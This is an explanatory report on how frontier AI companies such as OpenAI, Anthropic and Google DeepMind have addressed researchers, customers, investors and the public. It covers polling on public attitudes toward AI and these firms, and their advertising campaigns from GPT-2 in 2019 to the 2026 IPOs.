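# How frontier AI companies speak to the public, and what the public thinks of them

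## Who are the frontier AI companies talking to, and how did that change?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known American-owned examples. Until about 2022 they wrote mostly for people who could follow a machine-learning paper. By late 2026 they were also buying television commercials, and Anthropic had offered shares to the public. Most of the people they now address cannot test a technical claim about AI, so it matters what those people think of the companies and whether they believe them.

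### The companies and their customers

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone can use for free and heavier users pay for monthly. It also sells developers and businesses direct access to its models. By June 2026, it had started an advertising business, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026).

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the chatbot Claude and sells Claude Code, a tool that writes, runs and repairs software. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. About 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000 a year, according to the company's filing (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).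 The notes to the accounts show that about 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage and 20% from subscriptions (华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, 2026, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*; roughly, "I read the prospectus and finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users"). The subscription figure includes company plans, so individual subscribers must account for less than a fifth of the total.

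OpenAI's income, by contrast, comes more from consumers, but the two companies compete for the same business customers. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to Ramp data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp, a corporate-card company, has data only on its own clients' spending, so the comparison covers only a sample of the market.

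Google DeepMind is Google's AI research division. Google bought DeepMind, then a London startup, in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI group in 2023. Its models are called Gemini. Google builds them into its search engine, phones and office software, and rents them to businesses through its cloud service, where it also sells Claude. Google has had public shareholders since 2004 and makes large profits from advertising, so, unlike the other two companies, DeepMind has not had to raise its own money since the purchase.

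All three like to call themselves labs. In *From the AI company storybook*, Dahlgren finds this a little convenient for businesses that are run by seasoned executives and need to make money like any other. She argues that the companies use the same stories about themselves to sell to investors and customers, keep up employees' morale, and give regulators reasons to hold off. She admits to exaggerating and cherry-picking her quotations, so her essay is better as a guide to what to look for than as evidence of how often it happens. The word "lab" does fit the audience the companies started with.

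### 2019: GPT-2 and the researchers

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 had learned from 40 gigabytes of web text and could continue whatever a user typed in, matching its style. OpenAI published a technical paper with the post but withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news stories, impersonations and spam. It released a much smaller version for researchers to experiment with.

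OpenAI wrote the post mainly for researchers and governments. It gave researchers a table of ten benchmark results and asked them to work out when a lab should hold a model back. OpenAI conceded that some of them could rebuild GPT-2 on their own, so the delay would mainly allow time for that discussion. It advised governments to start monitoring what AI systems can do and how they spread. The original post ended by telling anyone excited by this kind of work that OpenAI was hiring. It mentioned the general public only as people who would have to become more skeptical of what they read online.

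In May, MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI revised its position to a "staged release", in which it would publish a small version, see what people did with it, and then publish a larger one. It had released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) in February. It followed with versions of 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model of about 1.5 billion in November. Between stages, outside researchers looked for ways people could misuse the model. In August OpenAI reported a finding from its partners at Cornell University that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which of GPT-2's articles to show. By then OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which supports its February guess that the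 delay could not last. It had testified in Congress about synthetic media in June, so officials were already part of its audience.

At this point OpenAI needed recruits, cooperation from rival labs and attention from government, and it had nothing to sell to households. Three of the seven people who signed the February post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic, where they continued to announce models together with warnings about them.

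### 2022: ChatGPT, a "research preview"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Little in the announcement suggests that the company expected a mass audience. OpenAI (2022) called the release a research preview and devoted much of the text to the training method, in which people rank several candidate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It then listed the model's faults, starting with answers that sound plausible but are wrong. In return for free use, OpenAI wanted feedback, especially on harmful answers it had not foreseen. Entrants in a feedback contest could win up to $500 in API credits, a prize suited to programmers, who could use the prepaid credits to run OpenAI's models in their own software.

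Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ChatGPT an "early demo of what's possible," as The Decoder reported at the time in *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. The technology was not very new. OpenAI had used the same training methods for an earlier model, InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. DeepMind had recently introduced a comparable chatbot, Sparrow, which could search the internet, unlike ChatGPT at the time. But DeepMind had presented Sparrow in a research paper, while OpenAI put ChatGPT on a web page where anyone with a free account could use it.

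ChatGPT became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to the HISTORY.com Editors' *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). OpenAI now reached the public through the product itself, so people who had never read anything from the company could form an opinion of its work by asking ChatGPT for a birthday poem. OpenAI needed these users for their corrections at first, and soon for their money as well. It introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023.

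### 2025: paid airtime

In 2025 the companies began paying to reach people who did not visit their web pages, starting with OpenAI's first Super Bowl commercial that February.

Anthropic counts the computing power its free users consume as a sales and marketing expense, along with advertising, staff and fees to partners. These expenses totaled $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026, by 华尔街见闻's calculation. Anthropic told investors that it offers free access largely to build awareness and habits, in the hope that some users will pay later. Many of the useful free users are programmers who try Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it. Anthropic also listed the risk that a rival with a stronger consumer business could reach those individuals first. So even a company that relies on business customers has a commercial reason to care what ordinary users think of it. OpenAI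 benefits more directly, because more users mean more subscriptions and, now that it sells advertising, more people to show ads to.

### 2026: shareholders

Both independent companies need a great deal of capital. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Private investors had covered such gaps until 2026, when the companies turned toward the stock market, where anyone with a brokerage account can invest.

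On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a draft prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI announced its own confidential filing a week later, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*).

Anthropic went first, making its prospectus public on October 26. On November 10 it began its roadshow, a round of presentations to investors, and expected a price of $70 to $78 a share (Anthropic, 2026). On November 18 it set the price at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic itself was selling 956 million shares, worth about $79 billion at that price before fees. The analyst Parekh (2026,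 *AI*) pointed out in his newsletter that the roadshow terms set aside 20% for retail investors, individuals who buy for themselves.

*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported in September that Altman had ruled out a 2026 share sale in an interview, citing the work still to do on safety and with governments. By December 1, the expected date was the first half of 2027. OpenAI was still raising private money, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that it had cut its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Altman's reason may be sincere, but a weak market for the shares would also have been a reason to wait, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each counted.

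Unlike a blog post or a commercial, a prospectus makes the company legally liable for misstatements in it. But the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

### Five audiences

The companies kept their old audiences as they added new ones. They still publish papers and recruit from the people who read them. Some audiences can find out much more than others without relying on what the companies say.

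| Audience | Who belongs to it | What they can check for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Scientists at universities, institutes and rival companies | Published methods and any model they can run; little about what a company keeps private |
| Developers and business customers | Programmers, and the firms that pay for AI tools | Whether the product does their own work well, and at what cost |
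| Investors | Funds, banks and private individuals who buy shares | Audited accounts, and statements that carry legal liability |
| Officials | Lawmakers, regulators and government agencies | Whatever the law lets them demand |
| General public | Everyone else, users and non-users alike | The answers on their own screens |

The specialist audience is researchers and developers, who can judge technical claims about AI or whose work depends on such claims. The general audience is people with no professional knowledge of AI, whether or not they use it. Investors and officials are somewhere between, since most are not experts but can hire them. One person can belong to several groups. For example, a programmer with a pension fund is both a developer and an investor.

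### Awareness, favorability and trust

Polls about AI companies measure awareness, favorability and trust, which are easy to confuse. Awareness is the share of people who say they have heard of a company or product. Favorability is whether people say they view it positively or negatively. Trust is people's willingness to rely on a company when they can't check what it does.

A father might use ChatGPT most evenings to turn whatever is in the fridge into dinner. He likes it and has recommended it at work. But when he wants to ask about his daughter's new prescription, he stops before pasting in the doctor's letter, because he doesn't believe what the company says about who can read his chats. He would tell a pollster that he has a favorable view of ChatGPT but doesn't trust the company behind it with personal information. He might even say that he has never heard of OpenAI, since the name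 he sees is ChatGPT. Because people can like and use a product without trusting the company that makes it, a growing number of users is weak evidence of trust, and distrust in a poll doesn't give much reason to expect that anyone is about to stop using the product.

A company is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance because it is competent, honest and well intentioned. The father may trust OpenAI less or more than it deserves. If the company handles his chats exactly as it promises, his caution means he misses some useful help. If it doesn't, a warm and well-made commercial could lead him into a mistake. More trust is therefore good only where the company has earned it, which opinion polls can't establish.

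Evidence of trustworthiness has to come from things outsiders can examine, and GPT-2 is an early example. In February 2019, researchers had to take OpenAI's word that the full model was too risky to publish. By November, they could download it and judge the warning for themselves. When a company sells access to a model without publishing it, outsiders can test its answers but still depend on the company for much of what they know about how it was made.

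## What does the public think of AI companies?

In most surveys, more Americans view AI negatively than positively, and few say they trust the industry to behave well. Opinions of individual companies are harder to measure, because only about half of American voters have heard of Anthropic, and many of those who have heard of it have no opinion. It matters a lot whether a pollster asks about AI, AI companies, Claude or Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but people often quote results about one as if they were about another. For example, Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, judged the industry's image largely from a question about AI in daily life that didn't mention any company.

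### AI itself

NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3, 2026, and found that 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one (Angelo, 2026, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*). AI's net score, the percentage with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative view, was −20. Only the Democratic Party (−22) and Iran (−53) scored lower. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, scored just above AI at −18.

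How much of this could be chance? Give each respondent +1 for a positive view, −1 for a negative view and 0 for anything else. The net score is the average of these numbers, p − q, where p is the positive share and q the negative share. The average of their squares is p + q, so the variance of a single answer is p + q − (p − q)². To get the variance of the net score, divide by the number of respondents, n:

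(0.26 + 0.46 − (0.26 − 0.46)²) / 1,000 = (0.72 − 0.04) / 1,000 = 0.00068

The square root of that is 0.026, or 2.6 points. About 95% of random samples fall within 1.96 times this distance of the true figure, so the margin of error is about 5 points either way. AI's true net score among registered voters was therefore probably between −25 and −15. The real margin is somewhat wider because pollsters weight their samples, counting some people's answers more than others' to match the population.

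AI's net score is clearly negative, but a two-point gap is too small to establish that people like it less than ICE. The net score also doesn't show how many people have no strong view. ICE had a better net score than AI even though more voters viewed it negatively (56%, against 46% for AI). AI's negative share was also smaller than either party's, President Trump's or Iran's. Its net score was low because so few voters viewed it positively.

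Other polls mostly show the same pattern. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all of which used probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, for example from phone numbers or postal addresses. It leaves out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability sample, 3% did.

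Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a May survey of 3,270 adults, conducted with Bentley University, in which 39% thought AI did more harm than good and 9% thought it did more good than harm. The most recent poll surveyed 2,545 adults in October for ABC News and the Washington Post. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Ipsos (2026), which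 ran the poll, gives a margin of error of 2 points for each percentage, including the effect of weighting.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Positive | Negative | Everyone else | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Feb 27–Mar 3 | 26% | 46% | 28% | −20 |
| Quinnipiac University | Mar 19–23 | 34% | 55% | 11% | −21 |
| Gallup | May 4–11 | 9% | 39% | 52% | −30 |
| Pew Research Center | Jun 22–28 | 9% | 52% | 39% | −43 |
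| ABC News | Oct 9–13 | 42% | 57% | 1% | −15 |

The net scores run from −15 to −43, and a lot of that spread comes from the answer options each poll offered. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. In Quinnipiac's poll, almost everyone took a side. Its "good" share was 25 points higher than Gallup's and its "harm" share only 16 points higher, so people in the middle may lean slightly positive when pressed. The comparison is rough because the polls differed in month, method and exact wording. But it's a reason not to read too much into Roser's observation that Pew's concerned respondents outnumber the excited ones by more than five to one, since many of the people in between would probably say something positive about AI if they had to choose.

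In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. A change of wording may account for part of the rise, because in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition first. In Gallup's surveys, the share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. Gallup's data look more like a return to early worries after two calmer years than a steady decline in opinion.

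Pew's newest survey, of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, suggests that Americans' views of AI have worsened further. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported that more people worried about AI moving too fast, and that expectations of its effect on the environment and on schools had become sharply more negative. In a poll the same month by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% said that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow its development, not stop it.

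One October poll conflicts with several larger surveys. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably between October 1 and 5, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The net score rose from −9 to +1, but if both samples were about as large as NBC's, chance alone could produce a change of about 8 points, so the true shift may have been small. A single conflicting wave shouldn't count for much, but it does show how unsettled opinion is.

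In the ABC News poll, people also rated AI far more favorably for themselves than for society as a whole. 50% called it good for them personally and 49% called it bad. Still, 15% chose "extremely bad" for themselves, while 3% chose "extremely good".

### The industry

Verasight, a survey company, asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 whether various kinds of companies do more good or more harm. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives these results:

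| Type of company | More good | Equal | More harm | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 38% | 42% | 20% | +18 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 35% | 34% | 31% | +4 |
| Artificial intelligence | 27% | 37% | 37% | −10 |
| Oil and gas | 25% | 34% | 40% | −15 |
| Social media | 16% | 33% | 51% | −35 |
| Prediction markets | 10% | 37% | 53% | −43 |
| Casinos | 10% | 30% | 60% | −50 |
| Tobacco | 7% | 19% | 75% | −68 |

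AI companies are unpopular here, but much less so than social media companies, with which people often compare them. The British picture is similar. In autumn 2026 about three in five Britons had a negative opinion of AI companies, according to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular, as the pollster itself noted in YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

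AI looks worse on a different measure. Morning Consult, which tracks opinions of thousands of brands, asks people whether they trust each one to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) ranked AI the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories, counting only people who were aware of each brand. The average AI brand had a distrust score of 25.5%, compared with 32.2% for tobacco. Social media had almost the same score as AI, 25.4%, although AI and social media are 25 points apart in Verasight's survey.

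Tenth place also means less than it might seem to, because most brands inspire little active distrust and a few percentage points can move a category far up the list. Hard seltzers came ninth, with 25.8%, and waxing ranked higher still. In the same report, more people trusted the average AI brand than distrusted it, giving it a net trust score of 8.5 in April 2026. That was down from a peak of 12.1 in October 2025, while the share of Americans using chatbots had risen from 31% in May 2024 to 49%.

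AI companies get some of their worst results on questions about their motives. When Verasight asked about the rules that AI companies had proposed for themselves, 9% of respondents thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 15% thought they were meant to do both equally, and a third weren't sure. Only 13% of Laughlin's respondents agreed that AI companies were upfront about the limits and risks of their products. However, that question asked people to tick the statements they agreed with, so the other 87% includes everyone who didn't know.

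The public also distrusts businesses that use AI. In Gallup's survey, 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. The question covers businesses in general, including banks and supermarkets, so the result doesn't measure trust in AI developers specifically.

### The companies by name

Many people can't judge the developers because they haven't heard of them. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,187 registered voters from March 13 to 20. Of these voters, 96% had heard of Google, 74% of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic, and 15% of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The researchers included an invented company, Moros, as a check, and only 1.8% claimed to know it, so few people were ticking boxes at random.

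People who have heard of a company may still have no opinion of it. Laughlin's March and April figures are for all American adults, including those who had no opinion. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | Don't know or no opinion | Net trust | Trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | 72% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | 58% |
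| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | 56% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | 65% |

Anthropic and Meta AI had the same net trust for different reasons. Meta AI had many supporters and many critics, while nearly three quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic. Google's Gemini was the clear favorite, and its net trust had risen 6 points in a year. Anthropic's had risen 1.4 points and OpenAI's had fallen 2.2, but these changes are too small to support firm conclusions.

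Many brand trackers leave out people who don't know the brand, which flatters the obscure ones. YouGov's Impression score, a measure of how much people like a brand, was 22.4 for ChatGPT and 15.2 for Claude, with an average of 10.4 for AI brands. YouGov calculates the score only among people who are aware of the brand. In Verasight's survey 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51% had heard of Claude. Suppose that people who have never heard of a brand have no impression of it, and so count as zero:

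- ChatGPT: 22.4 × 0.90 = 20.2
- Claude: 15.2 × 0.51 = 7.8

ChatGPT leads Claude by about 7 points among people who know the brands. In the population as a whole, it leads by about 12 points, and its score is more than two and a half times Claude's. The whole-population figures combine awareness figures and impression scores from different samples and different companies, so they show the size of the effect rather than precise scores. They also don't predict what will happen when more people hear of Claude, because the first people to learn about a product are often those most inclined to like it.

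Each company can cite a true figure that puts it first. Among customers, a narrower group still, Claude scored highest on YouGov's Satisfaction measure, with 62.5 to Gemini's 56.0 and ChatGPT's 55.0. But among people who had used a generative AI tool in the past 30 days, ChatGPT was the most popular choice, preferred by 33.7%, according to YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026).

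### The people who run them

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic are much less famous than their products. In Navigator Research's October survey, 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei. Altman's net favorability was −9 (13% favorable, 22% unfavorable) and Amodei's was −6 (6% favorable, 12% unfavorable). Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had much worse net scores of −20 (36% favorable, 56% unfavorable) and −26 (27% favorable, 53% unfavorable).

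Among respondents with an opinion, 39% viewed Musk favorably, 37% Altman, 34% Zuckerberg and 33% Amodei. Amodei has the best net score of the four mainly because so few people have heard of him.

The order was different in an August 2026 poll of Americans aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and Generation Lab, which asked whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reported that 35% trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, 31% Altman, 26% Google's Sundar Pichai and 24% Amodei. The other 65% distrusted Nadella, and at least as many distrusted each of the other eight leaders. Because Nadella's figures add up to 100%, the poll seems to have had no "never heard of him" option, so many of the young people who "don't trust" Amodei may not know who he is.

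Pollsters can avoid unfamiliar names by asking about AI leaders as a group. The results are also poor, with 12% of Laughlin's respondents agreeing that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy. But a group question, such as YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), asked in November, leaves people to decide which leaders to rate. Many Americans must be thinking of Musk or Zuckerberg, so the answers may have little to do with the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic.

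### How did Anthropic come 15th?

Every year the news site Axios and the pollster Harris rank the reputations of 100 companies. In May 2026, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th, Axios reported. It was Anthropic's first appearance, according to The Washington Times (2026). The way Harris makes the list mostly explains why Anthropic ranked so high, even though its industry is so distrusted and three quarters of the country have no opinion of the company.

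In December 2025, the Harris Poll asked 6,226 Americans to name the two companies with the best reputation and the two with the worst. Harris listed the 100 companies with the most mentions, good or bad. It then surveyed 18,523 people from February 13 to March 3, 2026. Each person rated two companies they said they were very or somewhat familiar with, on six aspects of reputation. About 325 people rated each company.

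Anthropic's score therefore comes from the minority who feel they know it. Alvarez and colleagues found that awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with a postgraduate degree than among those with no education beyond high school. Harris weights its raters to match the adult population, but weighting can't make them fully representative. If few people without a degree know Anthropic, those who do are probably unusual in other ways, such as working with software.

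A second reason, which applies to better-known companies too, is that people can dislike an industry and still think well of the companies they deal with. In Laughlin's report, the share of Americans who thought "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly was 14 points smaller than the share who thought they couldn't, yet the average named AI brand had positive net trust. The questions differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but people may associate "AI companies" with deepfakes and layoffs, and "Gemini" with help on their homework.

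In the ranking, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by 2026, according to Axios. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. With 325 raters per company, these figures are quite uncertain. If 120 of the raters were Democrats and 120 were Republicans, and individual scores typically varied by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error on the gap would be about 5 points either way. OpenAI's 12-point gap would be well outside that margin, and the change since 2024 probably would be too. Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction.

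Early in 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute may have won Anthropic admirers, but Harris had no earlier score for the company to compare with. The Washington Times attributed OpenAI's worsening reputation partly to its move away from its nonprofit origins, but Harris's ratings don't show whether this contributed to OpenAI's lower rank.

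### Who pays for the surveys?

The largest survey in this area was conducted for one of the companies, Anthropic. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the first results in June as the Anthropic Public Record. In the survey, 48% of respondents put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. The most common worry was job loss (64%), followed by people becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey.

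A company that pays for a survey can choose the questions, decide what counts as a yes, and withhold disappointing results. The 15% figure is some evidence against the cruder kinds of manipulation, since it is bad publicity for an AI company. Other results suit Anthropic better. It reported that 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, then pointed readers to its own proposals for regulation. Independent polling gives this finding some support. In Verasight's survey, 89% favored having outside evaluators review the most powerful systems before release.

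Anthropic counted people as worried if they chose any of the top four points on a five-point scale, so the 64% worried about job loss includes people who are only somewhat worried. It measured hopes by having people choose three from a list of 17, and it warned readers not to compare the two sets of numbers. The published results don't cover what people think of Anthropic itself.

Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 points, but this accounts only for chance. YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys online, and if they differ from other Americans in how they feel about technology, interviewing 50,000 of them doesn't remove the difference. The large sample does allow comparisons between states, though the margin of error reaches 9.1 points in Wyoming. Surveys of brands and industries generally have the same sampling weakness to some degree, because most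 rely on commercial online samples. The best surveys with random samples are about AI in general rather than AI companies.

Morning Consult, YouGov and Harris all sell reputation tracking to companies, so they gain when executives believe their company's reputation needs watching. Laughlin calls distrust a growing threat to the AI industry in a report that also invites readers to book a demonstration of Morning Consult's service. This commercial interest is a reason to look at the numbers before the headline, though not to doubt them.

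### Age, party and country

Young adults use AI the most and have become especially critical of it. In Verasight's survey, 16% of adults under 30 never used AI, compared with 34% of people over 65. In Gallup's survey, 47% of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. The share with at least some trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Tangermann reported that in June, for the first time, more than half of adults under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. They also view AI companies less favorably than people over 65 do. Verasight found that 21% of adults under 30 thought AI companies did more good than harm and 38% more harm than good, while people over 65 split almost evenly, 32% to 33%.

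Worry about work is one likely reason. In the Axios poll, 42% of Generation Z, roughly people in their late teens and twenties, expected AI to harm jobs and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials, the generation above them. But many older people distrust AI too. Laughlin found the highest average net trust in AI brands among millennials (17.7), with baby boomers (9.3) and Generation Z (4.1) well below. About 48% of people aged 65 and over did not trust AI at all. Older people seem to distrust a technology that many of them have never used, while much of the distrust among the young comes from people who use it.

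Party differences have grown and reversed. Democrats once thought better of technology companies than Republicans did, according to The Harris Poll, but they are now more negative about AI. In the ABC News poll in October 2026, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. The gap was smaller in Pew's June survey, where 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, as Roser noted. The Trump administration's support for AI may have reassured Republicans, although their trust in businesses' use of it also fell from 41% to 35% in Gallup's survey.

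The partisan divide is smaller than some coverage suggests. In Laughlin's tracking, Democrats' average net trust in AI brands was still positive in April, at 7.4, compared with about 18 for Republicans, although the Washington Times wrote that Democrats have almost no favorable view of AI companies. In Anthropic's survey, job loss was the most common worry in both parties, shared by 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans.

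British opinion of AI resembles American opinion. King's College London (2026) reported that 52% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed by Deltapoll in June 2026 thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023. In another King's College London study, 24% agreed that AI is positive for humanity and 39% disagreed. Among women, 18% agreed and 44% disagreed.

People in many other countries are much more trusting. Laughlin compared net trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries and found scores of 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 56 in Brazil, 22 in Germany, 21 in Japan, 18 in the United States and 11 in Britain. Canada came last at 3. Over the year to April 2026, the score fell in the United States, Canada and Australia but rose in most other countries with published trends, including Britain. His figures don't quite support his conclusion that distrust is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking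 countries, since Russia, Sweden and the Netherlands all scored below the United States. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than average, and people in some cultures are more inclined to answer any question positively. These effects could account for part of the 62-point gap between Nigeria and the United States, though probably not all of it.

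## What have the companies advertised, and did it work?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all run expensive commercials since 2024, most of which contain very little about how AI works. Google has shown Gemini helping a family and a cheese shop. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT in kitchens, on road trips and, most recently, in an Indian family's fight to keep its land. Anthropic started out much less well known, and its most famous commercials promote Claude by making fun of a competitor's plans. Some of the commercials have won prizes, but it is much harder to tell whether they have changed what anyone thinks of the companies.

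### Google's two embarrassments

During the 2024 Paris Olympics, Google ran a commercial for Gemini called "Dear Sydney". In it, a father says his daughter adores the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone and wants to write to her. He asks Gemini to help with the letter and to mention that his daughter plans to break McLaughlin-Levrone's world record one day. Google was telling parents that Gemini could help with things that matter to their children. Many viewers objected that a child's fan letter is worth sending because the child wrote it, and Google stopped airing the commercial during the Olympics.

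Google said the commercial had "tested well before airing", which is plausible. Such tests usually collect first reactions from people who have just watched an ad alone. They can't show how those people will feel a week later, after columnists and friends have pointed out what is wrong with it.

For the Super Bowl in February 2025, Google made 50 local commercials, one for each state, about small businesses that used Gemini. In the Wisconsin one, a cheese seller uses Gemini to write a product description, and the text on screen said Gouda accounts for 50 to 60% of the world's cheese consumption, which is far too high. After a blogger spotted the figure, a Google executive defended it by saying that several websites gave the same number, but Google edited it out before the game. The Verge, a technology news site, then found that the same description had appeared on the shop's website as early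 as 2020, years before Gemini existed. So Google seems to have advertised a writing tool with text that the tool hadn't written. The mistake was minor, but the shopkeepers Google was addressing had good reason to care about it, because they would publish Gemini's text under their own names.

### OpenAI, from the wheel to dinner

OpenAI's first Super Bowl commercial appeared at the same game. In "The Intelligence Age", animated dots form pictures of great human inventions and finish with people using AI. OpenAI spent $14 million on it, according to afaqs!'s *OpenAI's ads cast ChatGPT as life's quiet co-star*. The commercial presented AI as the latest in a line of inventions that starts with fire and the wheel, but gave newcomers little idea of what to type into ChatGPT.

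In September 2025 OpenAI tried something much smaller, a campaign of films about everyday uses of ChatGPT. In one, a young man needs a recipe for a dinner he is nervous about. In others, a brother takes his sister on a road trip, and a man follows a training plan until he manages a pull-up. The films were shot on 35mm stock and end with indie and 1980s music, which gives them a retro feel, according to Campaign Asia's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT campaign inspired by everyday moments*. DesignRush's *OpenAI Brings Everyday Stories to Screen in First-Ever Campaign for ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT helped to brainstorm characters and directions. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, said the campaign celebrated ChatGPT's users, who already numbered more than 700 million a week. The campaign claimed only that ChatGPT is useful in everyday life, which most users could confirm for themselves.

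The "retro" campaign that journalists discussed in June 2026 appears to consist of these same films. MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026) connected them to the company's plan to sell shares. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI leans on nostalgic, analog-style TV ads to humanize ChatGPT* (2026), MediaPost columnist Laurie Sullivan thought OpenAI was presenting its technology as something that lets people stay human, and was holding back from showing its full power. One technology writer she cited found the result too "denatured". The share sale may explain why OpenAI was still paying to show the films in June, but it is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI made them about nine months earlier.

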